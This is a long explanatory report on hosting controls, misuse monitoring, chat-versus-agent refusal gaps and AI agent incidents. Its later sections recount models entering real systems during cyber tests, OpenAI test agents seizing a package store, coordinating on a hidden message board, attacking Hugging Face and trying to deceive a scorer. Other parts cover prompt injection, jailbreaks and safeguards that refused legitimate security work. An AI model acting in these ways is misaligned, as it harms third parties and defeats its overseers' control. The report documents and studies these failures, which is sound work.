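2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The files on Hugging Face total 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format adds a scaling factor to each small block of numbers. Loading them takes twenty 80-gigabyte processors, not counting the memory needed for the conversation, while gpt-oss-120b needs only one. K3 uses just 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, which saves a great deal of computation but doesn't save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different parameters.

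Few people own such equipment. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* cites analysts who expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure. Most other users have to use Moonshot's service or a third-party host. On the day of the release, seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies. Most charged Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

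On OpenRouter, one such intermediary, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). On a similar gateway that Vercel runs for software developers, open-weight models processed 13% of tokens in April and 56% in August, but accounted for only 14% of spending in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

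These figures cover customers who shop among models and so are likely to care about price. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. In July Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for roughly a third of all use and 4% of revenue. Downloads are the best available sign of private use, but a poor one, because one user may download a model many times or never run it. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones.

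Any of these hosts could apply the controls that Moonshot gave up, and at least one appears to have done so. Anzen Research, which audited K3 after the release, warns that some of the refusals in its results came from the provider's filters and not from the model, which might have answered those requests.

Other evidence suggests that such filtering is patchy. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services, and safeguards barely hindered its work. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by retrying a few times. This is evidence that third-party hosts were not stopping offensive security work only if AISI rented the models from them rather than running them on its own machines.

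Hosts have a commercial incentive not to screen. A classifier costs money to run and sometimes blocks honest customers, who can switch to another host of the same model at the same price on a marketplace like OpenRouter. Developers of closed models also face competition, but their customers can't get the same model from a less careful seller. Screening would therefore work better if all large hosts had to do it.

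Moonshot's licence makes this more feasible because large hosts now need a contract with the company, which could write safety conditions into it. Governments can also regulate a commercial agreement with a Chinese company more easily than a download of open weights, for example through sanctions or the Commerce Department's power to block transactions with foreign adversaries. Interconnected reports the view of Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that American courts might treat such downloads as exempt transfers of information.

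Controls on hosting companies would apply to ordinary customers and, for a model of K3's size, to many criminals who can't afford the twenty processors needed to run it themselves. A government intelligence service could avoid the controls by buying the hardware, and smaller open-weight models can be run without a host, on a single machine. If the hardware became cheaper, more criminals could run the large models too.

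### The dispute over open release

When Moonshot released the weights, it gave up powers that many users saw as reasons to avoid hosted models. AISI, which has extensively documented the risks of open weights, also describes their benefits. It says an organisation can run a model without sending its data to the provider, adapt it to a special task, and rely on a version that nobody can alter or retire. Anthropic's customers had seen the value of a permanent version in June, when they lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days.

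Safeguards on hosted models also interfere with legitimate work. Moonshot reported how often this happened with its rivals' models on its in-house coding benchmark, which includes some security tasks. Of 80 tasks, Fable 5's safeguards rerouted 13 to its weaker substitute and Fable 5 refused one, while 10 triggered the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot has an interest in this comparison, but the false alarms are consistent with Anthropic's account of its wide safety margin.

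Limits on hosted models affect researchers more than most users. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. After an attack on Hugging Face's systems, American models refused to analyse the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a nearly leading model.

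Another argument for open weights is that a few companies should not have sole control of the strongest AI systems, as Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hall's article. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the same argument for poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these offer the processors that AI needs, so without open weights most governments would depend on foreign companies for access to AI. K3 is a poor example, since a country without large data centres would have to rent capacity in somebody else's to run it. Small models are better examples, such as one Mozilla mentions that runs on a phone without a signal and gives farmers in East Africa a diagnosis when they photograph a cassava leaf.

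Gomes also argues that restricting open weights may move the risk elsewhere without reducing it, because people who can't get a capable model openly will use unofficial copies, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, where nobody can observe them. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million of American AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

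Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how much misuse the restrictions prevent. Smuggling chips is also slower and more expensive than downloading a file. Gomes also notes that researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's retraining service, but a developer that discovers such an attack can close the account and change the service.

The argument is strongest for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, because withholding it would inconvenience honest users without hindering attackers. K3 did add something, since it outperformed GLM-5.2 on both hacking tests. Even so, Stoica doubts that America could have kept comparable models from malicious users by restricting its own developers, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. A national restriction can delay the spread of an ability only while the country's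 own developers are ahead, and AISI estimated that lead at four to seven months for hacking.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* calls the safeguards of Chinese models consistently weak. It cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while American models refused nearly all of them. The article concedes that users can inspect open-weight models and run them entirely on American hardware, which removes some of the risks of depending on a foreign supplier. Attackers remain a risk because they can run the models on their own hardware.

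Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer widen access in stages and publish the weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. Moonshot's release resembled this a little, with a hosted period and a government assessment before publication. But when the institutes tested the model, Moonshot had already announced that it would release the weights. The institutes published their findings on a Thursday, and Moonshot released the weights the following Monday.

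## Anthropic's detection of an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the accounts to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The attackers had no copy of the model's weights, so every step they gave the model passed through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could study the operation and cut the group off.

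### The campaign and the response

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Human operators chose the targets. Claude then searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators approved the main escalations, such as the move from scanning to attack and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The percentage is rough, since Anthropic doesn't specify whether it is a share of requests, steps or time.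 In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not explained how it linked the accounts. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. It also began developing new methods for investigating operations spread over many machines and accounts.

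The bans ended the group's use of Claude but not its access to the victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to some networks to other teams. Only the victims could close the back doors in their own servers, so notifying them mattered at least as much as banning the accounts.

Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. The report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise (the network addresses, domains and file signatures that other defenders could look for in their own records). Outsiders therefore couldn't check the attribution to China, the number of intrusions or the estimate of the model's share. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the report, which presents Claude as powerful and recommends AI for defence. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report does list attackers' addresses for several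 cases, and Microsoft had separately described one Russian group's methods two months earlier. These details make the later cases easier to believe, but they aren't evidence about GTG-1002.

### From a stored message to a ban

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss a campaign like this. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives a simpler example from Anthropic's own monitoring. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site, or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The host can only tell them apart by looking at many requests together.

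The detection process starts by storing prompts and replies. A language model then summarises each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's apparent purpose and any effects in the real world. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so the model can summarise them together, usually one user at a time. This second summary rates the apparent harm and cites the exchanges that support the rating.

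Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first summaries with the original exchanges. They judged that 96% were accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the use was harmful. The summaries of whole accounts were harder to evaluate. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered.

Anthropic links accounts partly through a second system, Clio, which groups similar conversations across many users. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system helped the company find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Clio's ordinary results conceal users' identities, but Anthropic can trace results from the safety version back to individual accounts, and only a few authorised employees have access to those results.

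A human reviewer first reads the summary of an account. If the summary suggests a violation, the reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and may then warn or ban the user.

| Step | Condition of hosting it needs |
|---|---|
| Logging | The host runs the model, sees the traffic and may keep it |
| Automated summaries | The host's software can read the stored traffic |
| Linking accounts | The host can tie traffic to accounts and compare them over time |
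| Human review | The host's staff may read the stored traffic |
| Bans | The host runs the model and can tie traffic to an account |
| New detectors | The host can change the system after release |

Monitoring still worked when Claude acted as an agent, because no step in it requires a person to read the model's replies before they take effect. However, it worked late, and it is better at ending a campaign than at preventing the first theft. Attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases completed some break-ins within two or three hours, and a system that depends on a pattern of requests and then a human decision may easily take longer.

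### Thirty days of logs

Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the host discards each request after processing it. That leaves no log to search for patterns, so Anthropic required 30 days of storage for Fable 5 from its launch. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of misuse that such a log can reveal. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards, and some espionage or extortion campaigns look like ordinary work until a classifier examines many requests together.

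Individual subscribers were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode businesses' existing zero-retention agreements. These businesses could either accept storage, which in some cases meant setting up a separate workspace or cloud subscription, or stay on weaker models. Willing reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models, and that financial, healthcare and legal firms couldn't adopt them because storing the data would have violated privacy rules.

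Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion on users' privacy. By default, its staff could not read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations that automated systems had flagged, and the system recorded each access in a log the reviewers couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted unflagged data after 30 days unless the law required the company to keep it.

The privacy objection is that these protections are promises from the company that holds the data. Some organisations could add their own encryption keys and audit logs, but ordinary subscribers have no comparable way to check. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that business prompts can contain privileged legal material, confidential financial information and drug-safety reports. A stored copy can leak, and a court can demand it. Ansari cites the argument that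 monitoring individual queries, unlike monitoring training runs, directly affects users' privacy. Automated systems also make mistakes, and a human reviewer can clear an innocent user only by reading that user's conversation.

This objection is strongest for customers who are well known to the host and have their own security staff. It is weaker for anonymous free accounts like those in the spam network, where only the host can notice misuse.

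In September Anthropic announced a compromise it developed with more than 100 customers. Its software will still examine a rolling window of traffic, but the logs can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then find people to handle the alerts.

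The arrangement works well when someone has stolen a company's login details, because the company wants to catch the thief and knows what its own employees were doing. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would then receive the warning. Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding which customers are eligible.

The new system was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that until then, eligible customers could use even Fable 5.2, released in November, with no data retention for their own internal applications. Live classifiers and enforcement systems still applied to their traffic, and Anthropic could withdraw the option, for instance after misuse. Anthropic was technically able to keep logs throughout, but chose not to for some of its strongest models' traffic because customers objected.

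### A hosted model whose host cannot read the traffic

OpenAI had previewed its own solution in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a scheme in which prompts and replies stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and report the type and severity of any activity they find to OpenAI, which can then act on the account without its staff seeing the conversation. Customers who appeal can choose to share the relevant text. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legally required reports.

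Confidential computing goes further, because it uses hardware to prevent the host from reading what its own servers process. Meta uses it for WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features such as summaries of unread messages. A request passes through five steps:

1. The phone obtains a credential that proves it is running the genuine app but doesn't identify its owner.
2. It connects through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address from Meta.
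3. The server's processor keeps part of its memory sealed off from the server's administrators. It signs a fingerprint of the software loaded there, and the phone checks this against a public record of approved versions.
4. If the fingerprint matches, the phone encrypts the message with a key that only it and the sealed area hold.
5. The model reads the message inside the sealed area and sends back an encrypted reply. The software keeps no copy afterwards.

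Meta still runs the model, so it can improve the refusals, withdraw the model or place a classifier inside the sealed area. But it has no readable log to summarise or review. Because the credential is anonymous, Meta can't tell who sent a blocked request or whether the same person sent a hundred others.

For message summaries this is a small loss, because criminals have little to gain from them. If Anthropic had run Claude Code this way in 2025, it would have lost the monitoring that exposed GTG-1002. A developer could design the sealed software to store earlier requests and release a narrow warning, much as OpenAI's scheme does. Users would then have to trust that the software releases nothing else, and the host would have to act on warnings that its staff can't check.

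### Work divided among accounts and providers

Even a host that reads all its traffic sees only what its own customers send. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not what happened to them elsewhere. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) makes the same point about a Chinese influence operator and says that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

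Attackers also use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who searched public software packages for API keys, the secret codes that let a company's programs use a model. The activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations and media entirely on stolen keys. The attack software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. It got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations the activist was tracking. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system and used the keys found there to continue the attack.

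When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the account leads investigators to its owner rather than the attacker. A ban interrupts an innocent customer's business while the attacker moves to another key, and an identity check doesn't help because the owner has already passed it. The host can look for a sudden change in how a key is used, or for habits that persist across accounts. Anthropic found influence operators who reused their written instructions almost word for word in hundreds of sessions, and it builds detectors from such habits.

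An attack is harder to piece together when the attacker splits the work between several companies' models. Anthropic shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities, but only after it has recognised an attack. If each host sees only a fragment that looks harmless by itself, none of them has anything to report. Hosts could pool their logs, but that would greatly reduce users' privacy, since companies they had never dealt with would have access to their conversations.

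### Attackers who run their own model

An attacker with an open-weight model can avoid providers altogether. In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, a piece of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). CyberScoop reported that PromptLock sent its instructions to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running models locally. The model helped it inspect, copy and encrypt files. PromptLock was a prototype, and Notebookcheck found no sign that anyone had used it against real victims. Researchers at New York University later identified it as their own experiment.

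The security company Dreadnode built prototype malware that uses the language model that comes installed on some Windows computers (Jack Clark, *Import AI 432*, 2025). Malware normally contacts its operator's server for orders, and defenders look for that traffic. The prototype gets its directions from the model on the victim's machine instead, so there may be no such traffic to detect.

Other malware that calls on AI models has moved beyond prototypes into active operations, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). For example, Russian military hackers used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model hosted online. The company that hosts the model will still have records of an operation like this if it keeps them.

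A server carelessly left open gives an attacker free computing power with less supervision. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 Ollama servers exposed to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 48% advertised the ability to use tools, for example to run code. Many were on home connections, and the researchers couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth. No single company can monitor these servers or ban the people who misuse them.

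*LLMjacking evolved* (Michael Clark, 2026) describes someone who used one such server in June 2026 to develop an automated hacking tool. Researchers at the security company Sysdig saw the tool attack only practice systems and couldn't establish what its developer intended. They could see this server's traffic, and the tool sent its full instructions with every request, so they learned how each part of it worked. Agents often have to resend such context, so a host that reads its traffic can learn more from them than from chat users. However, the owner of an exposed server would typically notice only an open port and a busier processor. In an attack that Sysdig investigated a month earlier, the model ran where the researchers couldn't see it, so they observed the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

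Defenders of a victim's network can still see those actions, whichever model produces them. A thief has to log in, move between machines and copy data, and ransomware has to encrypt files. Ordinary security software can detect all of this, but only on the network it protects, whereas Anthropic could see GTG-1002 preparing attacks on about 30 organisations at once and warn them.

People who can run models privately probably already have the capability needed for such a campaign. In AISI's simulated network attack, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it caught the group. A state agency could afford the hardware to run GLM-5.2. But in Anthropic's 2026 cases, attackers went to considerable trouble to steal access to Claude, perhaps because it is better than what they can run themselves, or because someone else pays for it. As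 long as attackers keep using Claude, monitoring hosted models will catch some of them.

### What the providers can count

All these threat reports can count only the misuse that the provider detects. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of every kind. A later Anthropic study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year. Neither figure measures how common misuse is, because both leave out attackers who avoided detection. A rise in bans may mean that attackers have become more active or that detection has improved.

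The same caution applies to Anthropic's September 2026 finding that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it described involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the absence of cyberattacks using these models, and it may well be right. But the study period began six months before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, not because they were typical. It would also have reported the same finding if it had missed a successful attack.

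Outside evidence can fill some of the gap. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian mercenaries. The operator had been using Claude to prepare daily radio content. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on use of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates for victims. Those investigations can uncover attacks that used another company's model or a private copy, although traces on a victim's network may not show which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

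## Refusals trained in chat and tested on agents

Usage monitoring exposed GTG-1002 only after the group had begun breaking into networks. Refusal training should work earlier, because the model declines the request. Experiments since 2024 show that refusals carry over only partly when a developer puts the model into an agent, and much better in some models than in others, even though the refusal behavior is stored in the weights.

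### What refusal training teaches

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests and rewards the model for declining them. The model learns to associate certain kinds of request with refusing. It doesn't necessarily learn which actions do harm, because in chat it can only write text.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how an agent also takes actions. A program called a wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a structured command. The wrapper runs the command and returns the result to the model without notifying the user, and this repeats until the model writes an ordinary answer. By the time the user reads that answer, the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

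A harmful task may also consist of steps that each look harmless. Finding someone's profile, reading their posts and sending them a message are innocent on their own, but together they can amount to stalking. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites research in which attacks built from individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Instructions can also come from someone other than the user. Rescorla gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise the user's inbox and leaks the other messages because one email contains malicious instructions. The model had no reason to refuse the user's request for a summary. Web pages and messages from other agents can carry instructions in the same way.

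### The same model in chat and as an agent

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expands them to 440 by varying the detail and the hints. Each task requires two to eight tools, all of them harmless imitations. On the public test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the tasks, GPT-4o 48.9% and Mistral Large 2 1.1%.

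The paper also compared agent tasks with chat-only versions. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of tasks in chat and 50.0% as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, so Claude's gap may be only three tasks. A simple jailbreak widened that gap, with Claude refusing 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent.

BrowserART, from the same year, tested web-browsing agents on 100 harmful behaviours. Cartagena and Teixeira report that an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of them after people rewrote the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. The rewriting may explain part of the difference. Results also vary with the choice of tasks. In *SafeArena* (2025), another test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of harmful requests, a far lower share than in AgentHarm.

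Researchers can exaggerate the gap between refusal rates in chat and in agents by miscounting refusals in chat. A model without tools may reply that it can't access a database, which doesn't show that it is unwilling to help. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such replies as refusals only if the model also objects to the harm. But the gap can be large even when the request and the model stay the same. In an experiment in *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), refusals of harmful requests fell from 58% in chat to 3% in an agent setting.

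Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that all six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in writing. They scored only the final message, so the refusals they counted came too late to prevent the call. In four of the six professional fields they covered, they counted any use of a tool that could reach sensitive data as forbidden, even if the model did not then reveal the data.

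Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, in chat and with tools. They calculated the gap as follows:

gap = requests that the model refused in chat but answered with an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests that it refused in chat

This leaves out requests the model would have helped with anyway. The last column covers runs whose system prompt included a safety reminder.

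| Model | Refusals in chat | Gap | Gap with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low figure is partly misleading because the model used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The chat and tool versions of each request also differed slightly in wording, because the tool versions named the tools.

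To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests, and used the difference to measure its tendency to refuse. This tendency dropped in four of the five models when they had tools, and a lower value predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Stronger adjustments prevented nearly all unsafe calls but also blocked harmless work or garbled the output. Developers therefore probably can't close the gap just by strengthening refusals. They also have to train the model to choose safe actions.

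The gap remained in these models, although a reminder in the system prompt nearly eliminated it in two of them. Cartagena and Teixeira tested models that are now about a year old, and Gupta and colleagues tested smaller ones. Their results therefore can't show how large the gap is in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to act safely as well as answer safely.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

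Refusal training is meant to make models decline users' harmful requests. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those organisations.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three such incidents, found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that this review had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off its cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

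Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target because their names were similar, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after failing to abort its task.

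Anthropic first described these as mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it retracted this explanation in an alignment assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

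The models differed, however. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued on most reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance. None of the models pursued goals beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic had already reported milder versions of this behavior in its system cards. Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business test, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic's checks before release had not predicted break-ins this serious. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this test, so their rate in the real world could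 be lower.

Training explains part of the difference. Anthropic had prepared training exercises with impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left them out when it trained the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

Such incidents can also happen without a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems.

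### The attack on Hugging Face

The most extensive incident began when OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can write working attacks on software flaws. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access. The agents could still get software from a shared internal package store.

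According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in training had discovered in May that they could leave one another notes in this store. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the tests, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to be stopped. The store failed on 4 July, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board, and on 9 July one of them reached the internet through another flaw in the store.

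*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test and had a general method within hours, but they wrongly suspected that the automatic scorer would reject obvious cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

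Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5%. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI recognised its own agents' work on 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

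OpenAI had all the control that hosting gives a developer. It ran the models, recorded what they did and could have ended the tests at any time. A person also looked into the alert in June. But nobody checked each action before it took effect or recognised what the pattern of actions meant.

The safeguards in OpenAI's products might have prevented the attack. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions of Codex, its programming agent, reduced attempts to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of the rate in the tests. This evidence comes only from OpenAI, because the independent inquiry didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around obstacles, and that they did so more as training went on. A system prompt can suppress this tendency while it is in place, without removing it from the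 weights.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

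These safeguards reacted to harmful text that investigators needed to understand. This was the opposite of the failure in agents, which may accept a harmless-sounding task and do harm. Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. Vetted access to hosted models could also help if defenders obtain it in advance.

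### Why teams acted less safely

OpenAI's agents had worked together against the rules of their test. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team of agents cooperating on assigned work may produce a less safe result than a single agent using the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost was therefore at least

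(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose a balance. A team of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 with two weaker models. In another task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

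Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer agent built its own part, and teams tested the whole program on patient data less often. When agents noticed missed cases, they were more likely to ignore them or pass the problem on.

To check this explanation, the researchers recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

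Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent and nearly closed the gap on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

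The researchers tested only Claude models and treated a single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money, so its choice was not simply a mistake. Making every agent take more initiative could also be dangerous, because the agents in the break-ins went far beyond their assignments, even though those in the sepsis task kept too strictly to theirs.

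### Controls built for agents

Rescorla says current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, similarly told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model.

| Control | Who applies it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for tools, files and accounts | The organisation using the agent | Somebody knows in advance what the task requires |
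| Sandbox | The organisation or the model's host | Nothing inside the sandbox offers a way out |
| Confirmation before irreversible acts | A person or a second model | The reviewer understands the action |
| Agent identification | The organisation and the services the agent uses | The agent uses only its own credentials |
| Checks by outside services | Each service | The service recognises abuse in time |

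Permissions limit what an agent can do without changing what it tries to do. When Cartagena and Teixeira added rules that blocked forbidden calls, all six models leaked less personal information but attempted just as many forbidden calls. The agent can still do anything the rules omit. Permissions can also be too broad. Rescorla notes that some tools let an agent run any command on the user's computer.

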